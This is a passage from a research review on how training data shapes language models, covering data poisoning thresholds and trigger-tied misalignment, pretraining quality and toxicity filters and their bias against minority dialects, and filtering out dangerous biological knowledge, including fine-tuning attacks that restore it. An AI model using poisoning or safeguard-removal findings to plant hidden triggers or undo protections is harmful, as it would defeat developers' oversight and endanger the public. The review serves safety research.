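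The same number of examples can have a small or large effect depending on the rest of the training data, so a fixed number is not a reliable limit. If 250 pages give Sydney as the capital of Australia and 100,000 similar pages give Canberra, the model should still be unlikely to answer Sydney. The 250 pages would matter much more if they were the only ones to use a particular format, because the model could then learn to give the wrong answer in that format.

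Calculating the share of bad examples within each recognisable group, such as those from one source or with one template, is more useful than calculating it across the whole dataset. Suppose a fine-tuning set has a million examples, and 800 of them come from a supplier whose prompts all begin with the same header. If every reply from this supplier endorses the user's false beliefs, the bad examples are only 0.08% of the dataset but 100% of the examples with that header. The other 999,200 examples may teach the model to behave this way only when the header is present. Clarke and colleagues suggest that removing or standardising such headers before mixing the data might help, but they have not tested this.

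Training a model on the suspicious batch alone can hide or exaggerate the effect the batch has in the full mixture. The 5,000 number lists had no visible effect until clean lists were added, while the financial advice caused broad misalignment alone but almost none after dilution. Influence functions have a similar weakness because they ignore how an example's effect changes with the rest of the data. Retraining with and without the batch is more reliable if the rest of the mixture stays the same, and the comparison should cover ordinary prompts as well as prompts that share the batch's topic, format or source.

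Testing a single mixture can miss a threshold or a peak in the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing a series of shares while holding the questions, the total number of examples and the amount of training fixed. Because the total is fixed, the number of bad examples rises with their share. To separate the two effects, a developer also needs runs that keep the number of bad examples fixed and vary the amount of clean data.

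| Shape | Setting | Numbers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-constant count | Planted documents in pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents are enough from 600 million to 13 billion parameters; 100 are not | No other text contradicts the behaviour after the trigger |
| Power law | Corrupted pretraining tokens (Halder and colleagues) | Damage grows as a non-integer power of the share | Possibly heavy-tailed data |
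| Early rise, then levelling off | Misaligned fine-tuning data in Qwen2.5-7B (*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*) | Deception up 3.9 points at a 2% share and 7.4 points at 20% | Unknown |
| Threshold | Bad advice or code in GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | Misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code; internal change at 5% | Gradual change that tests detect late |
| Rise and fall | German number lists (Clarke and colleagues) | 0% with no trait examples, 58.7% at a 30% share, 0% with only trait examples | Clean examples show that the trigger, not the task, predicts the trait |
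| High only in context | Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat in GPT-4o (Dubiński and colleagues) | With a code-like prompt, 22.3% at a 20% share and 25.0% at 90%; otherwise below 0.4% | The model ties the behaviour to features of the bad examples |

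## Filtering pretraining text for quality and toxicity

Pretraining datasets contain billions of pages, so developers cannot retrain a model with and without each suspicious batch. Instead, they use automatic filters that discard every page on the wrong side of a threshold. Quality filters target text that developers expect to teach a model little, such as spam and broken pages. Toxicity filters target insults, threats and obscenity. Whether quality filtering helps depends largely on how much compute is available to train on the data, while the value of toxicity filtering depends a lot on what developers do to the model after pretraining.

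### How the filters work

The simplest filters are fixed rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how the developers of C4 filtered one monthly snapshot of Common Crawl. They dropped very short pages and any page that a language classifier gave less than a 99% probability of being English. They then removed every page containing any word from a blocklist of "bad" words, which was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The blocklist includes "sex", so it can remove medical advice as well as pornography.

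Other rules detect text that is not normal prose. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a repetition filter, which removes a page if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short phrases are duplicates. A stop-word filter removes any page with fewer than two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of".

A quality classifier learns to distinguish a reference set, often Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. It then scores every page, and developers keep those that score above a threshold. In a newer version, a large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learns to predict the ratings.

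*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that drawing a different random sample of reference examples for a quality classifier changed the final language model's performance more than the randomness of training did, and strongly affected which subjects the filter kept. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that these classifiers help by discarding poor text, not because the text they keep resembles the reference set. The classifiers also respond to irrelevant features such as length. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that scores shift for languages missing from a classifier's training data, so one threshold can be stricter for some languages than for others.

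The most common toxicity classifier in this research is Perspective API, which was trained on human ratings of online comments. Its score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Lowering the filtering threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 therefore also removes pages that are less likely to be toxic, which can include harmless pages that share words with abusive ones.

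### How a low error rate can hide a large loss

Suppose a filter processes a million harmless pages, of which 1,000 are in a minority dialect that it handles badly:

| | Harmless pages | Wrongly removed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority dialect | 999,000 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Minority dialect | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| All pages | 1,000,000 | 10,390 | 1.04% |

The overall error rate is barely higher than the majority's. A check of 1,000 random pages would include only about one in the minority dialect, so it would almost certainly miss the problem. To find it, a developer would have to sample that dialect separately, and the same is true for a rare subject.

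The C4 blocklist had a similar effect. It reduced the dataset by 7.6%, from 395 million pages to 365 million. But Dodge and colleagues found that it removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the remaining pages were in African American English. Given the 42% removal rate, the blocklist removed roughly 185,000 pages in that dialect, about 0.6% of all removed pages.

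Some of those pages were probably offensive, and the figures are approximate because the program that identified dialects was trained on tweets. However, only 31% of a sample of 100,000 removed pages fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among removed pages that mentioned the word "gay", the researchers judged 36% of a small sample to be non-offensive or non-sexual.

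*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that quality filters modelled on Wikipedia and similar sources favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Language classifiers are also unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online, so they can remove such text before any quality filter scores it.

### Unfiltered text with plenty of compute

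Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the best model if compute is no obstacle. They drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and applied five filters to it:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without much duplicated text | 45.3% |
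| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three rules and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each dataset until the loss stopped improving or they reached their compute limit. The main measure was the average loss on three collections of cleaner text, including educational web pages.

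At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the full pool never seemed likely to catch up with the models trained using the first four filters in the table. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the full pool eventually reached a lower loss than those trained on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models did so sooner. A billion-parameter model trained on the full pool had the lowest loss overall, 3.37. This is surprising because the test text was in English and over 70% of the pool failed the English filter.

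The result applies when data is scarce and compute is plentiful. The DCLM-Baseline version of the pool contained about 14 million tokens. Training on 10 billion tokens would require about 15 passes through the full pool but over 700 through this subset. After that many passes, a model has little left to learn from the filtered text, while the full pool still contains less useful but unfamiliar material.

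### Adding junk on purpose

To find out how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the pool. One was strings of invented words, each three to eight random letters long. The other was extra web pages with their words shuffled.

Adding random strings or shuffled pages to the training data harmed the 15-million-parameter model however long it trained. Larger models trained with random strings did nearly as well as those trained without them, and some larger models benefited from the shuffled pages. At 330 million parameters, adding up to several times as much shuffled text as real text produced a lower loss than real text alone after about 11 billion training tokens. A mixture with eight times as much shuffled text had not caught up by 100 billion tokens but was still improving. A shuffled page retains some information, since "France" and "Paris"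 still occur together when the sentence linking them is scrambled.

The researchers explain the importance of size with a simplified linear model that has to learn several tasks from separate kinds of input. The model's rank, r, limits how many independent patterns it can store. Its lowest possible error is:

lowest error = unavoidable noise + sum of σⱼ² for all patterns j beyond the r strongest

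In the simplest case, each pattern belongs to one task, and its σ² is larger when the task is more common. Suppose a common useful task has a σ² of 5, a junk task 3 and a rare useful task 1. A model of rank 2 stores the first two and loses the rare useful task, which it would have room for if the junk were removed. A model of rank 3 stores all three, so the junk does no harm. This resembles the limited-storage account of Gu and colleagues, in which small models do not learn facts below a certain frequency.

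A large model can still learn plausible falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach a model that error, because nothing distinguishes those pages from accurate ones. To estimate how common such pages are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one. Most pages did neither. A check this small could easily miss rare subjects on which most pages are wrong.

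Shuffled text also slightly harmed predictions at the start of a document. The model has no earlier text there to show whether the document is shuffled, so its predictions have to allow for both possibilities.

### Extrapolating to the whole web

The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the size of the pool. For models with a billion parameters, the full pool overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass when the pool contained 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

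Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either four passes through the data or 600 training tokens per parameter. Both extrapolations predicted that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps in training. The researchers put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, one two-thousandth of the predicted crossover, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

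Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Using 10³⁰ FLOPs for four passes over the pool would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, so agreement between two curves fitted to the same small experiments supports it only modestly. The experiments did not cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, or training after pretraining.

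### Filtering with a fixed budget

Developers usually have a fixed amount of compute and more web text than they can use. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering under these conditions. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, drawn from C4, the Pile or FineWeb. FineWeb had 4.13 trillion tokens, so a training run needed only about 4% of it. Compared with random selection, their filter improved average performance on eight benchmarks by 1% to 5% in relative terms.

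The gains varied between tasks. One version of the filter raised scores on the ARC science questions by 14%, but raised scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, by only 1.4%. A standard educational-quality classifier raised ARC scores by 11% but made almost no difference to most other tests. The "unfiltered" datasets had already been through basic cleaning, so these results show the value of adding a second filter, not of filtering raw web pages.

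If filtering leaves too little text for a long training run, developers can repeat it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through RefinedWeb, a less strictly filtered dataset ten times as large, using the same total number of training tokens. Repeating DCLM-Baseline gave better benchmark scores at several compute budgets, provided that the researchers increased weight decay to limit overfitting. In a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling weight decay raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. One pass through ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550, so repetition still lowered the score. Fang and colleagues expect the less filtered dataset to give better results when data is much scarcer than compute.

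| Study | Conditions | Better data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | 172 billion tokens chosen from existing datasets | Filtered | Eight benchmarks |
| Fang and colleagues | Same total tokens, with up to ten passes through the filtered data | Filtered | 22 benchmark tasks |
| Mohri and colleagues | Small pool and as much training as helps | Unfiltered, from 330 million parameters | Average loss |

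These results are compatible because filtering helps when there is too little compute to train on every page, and hurts when there is enough. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* similarly found that the best share of data to keep depends on the available compute.

The choice of measure may also explain part of the difference. Saada and colleagues (2025), cited by Mohri and colleagues, found that a quality classifier can improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. A developer who cares about exam-style questions may therefore prefer a stricter filter than one who wants to model text in general.

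### Losses that an average can hide

A filter can improve a model on average and still make it worse on some kinds of text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered by a quality classifier at different thresholds. They fine-tuned and tested the models on question-answering tasks from several fields. The table shows the change relative to a model trained on all the data.

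| Share of data kept | All questions | Biomedical questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5% | +6.1% | −2.2% |
| 73% | +1.2% | +1.8% | −3.5% |
| 46% | +0.7% | +1.7% | −6.7% |

These fields are broad, so losses on a single rare subject could be larger without affecting the average. The classifier's scores did not predict which fields would benefit. It rated books among the highest-quality text and biomedical papers among the lowest, but filtering improved results on biomedical questions and worsened them on questions about books.

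Some filters are likely to discard good pages because similar pages are poor. The filter of Busa-Fekete and colleagues groups pages by similarity and has a language model rate up to 100 samples from each group. It discards the whole group if the average rating is below a cut-off, which the researchers set at 0.5 or 1 out of 5. Suppose that 95 pages in a group deserve a 0 and five deserve a 5. The average is 0.25, so the filter discards the five excellent pages with the rest. The filter splits groups with intermediate averages and checks them again, but this group's average is too low for that.

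Quality filtering can also favour text with many copies. Fang and colleagues found that pages with many near-duplicates were more likely to pass the DCLM-Baseline classifier. Such pages also seemed to be more useful within the filtered dataset. They kept one copy of each page that originally had at least seven copies, which left less than 4% of the documents. A model trained on these scored 45.8 on the 22 tasks, compared with 44.4 for a random sample of the same size. It scored lower on MMLU, a broader test of academic knowledge, at 40.0 compared with 42.2. Widely copied pages may be good training material for common tasks, but keeping only those pages excludes text that occurs only once.

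### What toxicity filters remove along with toxicity

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing pages above three different Perspective toxicity thresholds. Each model then generated 25 continuations of each web-text prompt. The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of the 25 as toxic, and the loss on test pages with the lowest and highest toxicity scores.

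| Pages kept | Toxic output after toxic prompts | Toxic output after other prompts | Loss on least toxic pages | Loss on most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Even the mildest filter made toxic output much rarer, but it also raised the loss on the most toxic pages by 0.54. Only about 0.6% of C4 pages are this toxic, so the change adds roughly 0.003 to the average loss, which a developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice.

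The filters made the model worse at predicting toxic text, which a developer may want, but also worse at predicting harmless text. The loss rose more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, and more on African American English than on White-aligned English. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted that text best.

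Human raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic. But after strong filtering, most outputs that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic were false positives. For the model with the strictest filter, 30% of outputs that Perspective classified as toxic contained the word "gay". Filtering further to improve the automatic score could therefore remove more harmless text without making the model less toxic in people's judgment.

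In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern with methods that change a model after pretraining. One method doubled GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They attribute this to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Many abusive comments target minorities, and annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, so the classifiers learn to associate identity words and dialect with toxicity.

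Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data also makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at detecting toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. The best detectors were trained on data with the least toxic pages removed.

Toxicity filtering also made the models worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Removing the 39% of C4 with the highest toxicity scores lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. The smaller dataset may account for some of the drop, but a quality filter that removed even more data slightly improved performance. A more likely cause is that toxicity often occurs in good writing. Books were among the highest-quality sources in the Pile, but they also had the highest toxicity scores because they contain strong language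 and sexual themes.

### Whether toxic data makes toxicity easier to remove

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether, given these drawbacks, developers should leave toxic text in and correct the model afterwards. The researchers trained OLMo-1B models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so a reduction in clean text could not explain any harm to the models.

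Their reasoning is geometric. A language model seems to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

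Each v is a direction of length 1, so the overlap lies between 0 and 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along the direction for informal speech, compared with 2 units if the overlap is 0.2.

In a very small model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. Its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of it. They expected toxicity to behave the same way in a language model. They did not measure entanglement directly in OLMo-1B, but simple classifiers detected toxicity from the model's activations slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

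The main test was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it generates text. The table shows average toxicity on two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text.

| Training data and steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
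| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at almost the same loss. With stronger steering, its advantage depended on the test. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar losses, and the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen but not on RealToxicityPrompts.

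Results from ordinary post-training gave mixed support for including 4chan data in pretraining. After DPO, toxicity on Toxigen was 27.5 for the model pretrained with 10% 4chan data and 38.9 for the model pretrained without it. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models differed by less than two points. With steering, the benefit of 4chan data shrank when it made up more than 10% of the pretraining data.

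The experiment does not show that developers should keep all toxic pages. When Li and colleagues added 4chan text, it made up at least 5% of the data, a larger share than the toxic pages Mendu and colleagues found in any of their three web datasets. 4chan posts also have a distinctive style, so a model may separate them from other text more easily than it would scattered abuse. Developers who release a model's weights have another reason for caution, because users can run the model without steering.

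### Replacing harmful text with explanations

A model may need to know about harmful subjects without reading harmful text in its original form. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds to the method in the row above.

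| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on text with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts about why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models less safe by this measure. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. This fits earlier studies in which filtered models were worse at detecting toxicity, but the difference of five percentage points is modest, and the strictly filtered dataset also lacked much of the variety found in harmless text.

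Adding new text produced the larger improvements. For instance, one original page was an archive entry for a postcard of a 1920 lynching, and the rewritten version was a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewriting preserved the historical facts, and models trained on the rewritten text did about as well on standard benchmarks as those trained on the original. Marking harmful passages with a special tag reduced successful requests further, to about 8%.

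The experiment does not establish that models must be exposed to harmful subjects to be safe, because the additional texts also demonstrated the desired behaviour, which the original pages did not. Rathi and Radford removed medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) and found that developers could still align the resulting models on medical subjects.

Safety examples may not need to be present throughout pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose last 500 million pretraining tokens were either safety-related text or ordinary web text. After identical further training, refusals of harmful requests had eroded less in the models that ended with safety text (7.2 versus 11.8 on one test, and 35.7 versus 51.2 on another). A single pass through 219 million tokens of safety text produced most of the benefit, so repetition was not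 the main cause.

The pretraining experiments on toxicity by Welbl, Longpre, Li, Maini and their colleagues all used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues found that the effect of low-quality text can reverse as models grow, so a toxicity threshold that works for these models may be wrong for much larger ones.

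## Filtering pretraining data to remove dangerous knowledge

Developers filter out text on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, so that the model will be unable to help with them, even if someone tries hard to make it. They filter out toxic text for a different reason, to change how the model writes. Removing dangerous knowledge should leave the model good at everything else, including related subjects such as medicine. The removal should also be hard to reverse. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them further.

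The main alternatives to filtering come after pretraining. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or use "unlearning" methods that try to disrupt what it already knows. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can often undo either. The effect of filtering might last longer, because the model would have no stored knowledge to recover.

### Removing biology from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

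In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 550 billion tokens with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the data.
2. A small classifier that checked the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

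The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage with more scientific text. The weak version used the classifier in the final stage only, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to training compute.

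The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to biological threats. They dropped the 32% of questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model had to score each answer without seeing the other options. Guessing would score about 25% in both versions.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
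|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, options visible | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed subject, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General academic knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The strong filter reduced accuracy to chance when the options were hidden. Both filtered models still did better than chance when the options were visible, perhaps because the options still contained some clues. The general scores changed little, apart from a gain on one reading test that accounts for nearly all of the weak filter's higher average.

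O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

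### Why filtering works better on facts than on toxicity

These results seem to conflict with the toxicity studies, in which filtering sometimes made models easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because knowledge is learned differently from propensities. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests, requires no precise information, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. A specific scientific fact appears in only a small share of documents, and a model that was not trained on those documents has few other ways to learn it.

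O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from Maini and colleagues' study of harmful web text, and found that filtering did not consistently make those models more resistant to fine-tuning. This result is consistent with the explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as speculation. But the two sets of models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

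Rathi and Radford give a related explanation for why a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its pretraining data. The model only has to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxicity is harder to recognise because abusive text mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Useful information about a subject often appears in documents about something else. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, so Rathi and Radford tested a filter that works on individual tokens. They removed medical text as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology.

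In one study of token filtering, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a classifier to label the rest of the data. They tested two ways of filtering these tokens. Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. Token removal also leaves them out of the training loss, but replaces them with a placeholder so the model cannot read them. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could raise the loss on medical text by as much as document filtering while doing less harm to performance on biology.

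The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the damage as a compute slowdown. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss. If loss were proportional to compute^(−0.05), for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown a 19% higher loss. But the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered ones also gave far fewer correct answers to common health questions, with one writing that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

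Token removal also made refusals easier to train. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer other requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. However, token filtering does not allow fine control within the removed subject. Classifiers using the filtered models' activations had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so it could be hard to train such a model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

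### What happens when a filter misses some of the data

When Rathi and Radford added errors to the token labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removed more tokens, including many harmless ones. Larger models could still learn most of the subjects worth keeping from the remaining text, though stricter filtering lowered performance on every subject to some extent. A classifier trained on labels for whole documents or sentences, rather than individual tokens, was only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens.

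Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, derive a formula for the effect of leaving some of the data in. They trained models on chess games, web text and other data, but removed some or all of the training signal for one skill, such as responding to check. For a model that keeps a share f of this signal:

odds of a correct response ÷ odds with all the signal = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

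The odds are the probability of a correct response divided by the probability of an incorrect one, and the formula compares models that are equally good at everything else. The symbol τ (tau) measures how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as the models improved, which gives these results:

| Share of the signal kept | Odds kept by a weaker model | Odds kept by a stronger model |
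|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 16% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 57% | 51% |

A perfect filter reduces performance more as models improve, which may explain why filtering becomes more effective with scale. If the filter misses a tenth of the material, the model keeps at least a tenth of the odds it would have without filtering, however good it becomes. The formula closely predicted results for chess, and for capital cities in models with 7 billion parameters. For other skills, the researchers had to adjust it to fit the data.

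Missing labels weakened filtering in real text too. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered subjects such as virology and cybersecurity out of the training data for an 800-million-parameter model. When half the data had no labels, the model learned these subjects about as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Their alternative method, which confines such knowledge to weights that can be removed, was less affected by missing labels.

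A classifier's test score may not show how well it works as a filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a report from Anthropic, compared ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier on the test documents, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.96, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Filtering with the small model lowered the trained model's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge. Adding the prompted classifier as a second check raised that accuracy slightly above that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the test documents, which were synthetic, differed too much from real pretraining documents.

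Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. They found no significant drop on harmless tests. The unfiltered model already did poorly on the dangerous questions, so the result provides little evidence about filtering's effect on a model that does well on them without filtering. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

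### Protein models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, helped to test filtering in protein language models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained versions of ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the dataset.

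Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, but changed their loss on other proteins by at most 0.008 nats. In another test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation with laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 for viral proteins in models trained on unfiltered data, but by only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

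These averages combine very different results for different viruses. One virus family accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss on viral proteins in the largest model. The unfiltered models were also best at predicting this family, so performance on it had the most room to fall. In the mutation test, this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had any effect.

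Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed, which almost completely restored performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. The estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the sequences, but most of them are public.

Filtering may also fail to remove all dangerous knowledge from biological models. The data company Scale reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model trained on filtered data, and that common techniques can recover it.

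### Why the studies disagree about durability

*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as resistant to fine-tuning, while the protein study concludes that it is not durable. The attacks in the two studies cost about the same: Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars. However, the studies used different standards for durability. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with post-training safeguards, which fail much sooner, while the protein study considered what an attacker could afford.

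The studies also measured recovery differently. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text and counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Study and model | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Resisted up to 305 million | 0.055% | Questions about the subject |
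| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion, document filter | 100,000 | 0.0005% | Loss on medical papers |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion, token filter | 230,000 | 0.001% | Loss on medical papers |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Under 1.4 billion | Under 0.45% | Loss on viral proteins |

A model can reduce its loss on medical papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary, which takes far less text than learning the facts. The very low figures for medicine therefore do not mean that 100,000 tokens would teach a model to answer medical questions. Protein models may need more data because they have to learn each virus family largely from its own sequences. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families, predictions for the others changed little.

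The effect of model size on recovery also depends on the unit of measurement. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover the filtered knowledge, while the protein study found the opposite. Part of the reason is that the larger language models had also trained on more text, whereas all the protein models trained on the same amount of data. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with document filtering, models from 113 million to 1 billion parameters all needed between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens, although pretraining grew ninefold. The compute needed still rose about sevenfold, because each token takes more compute to process in a larger model. In the protein models, the number of tokens also rose, because the larger models had a larger gap to close, even though they learned faster.

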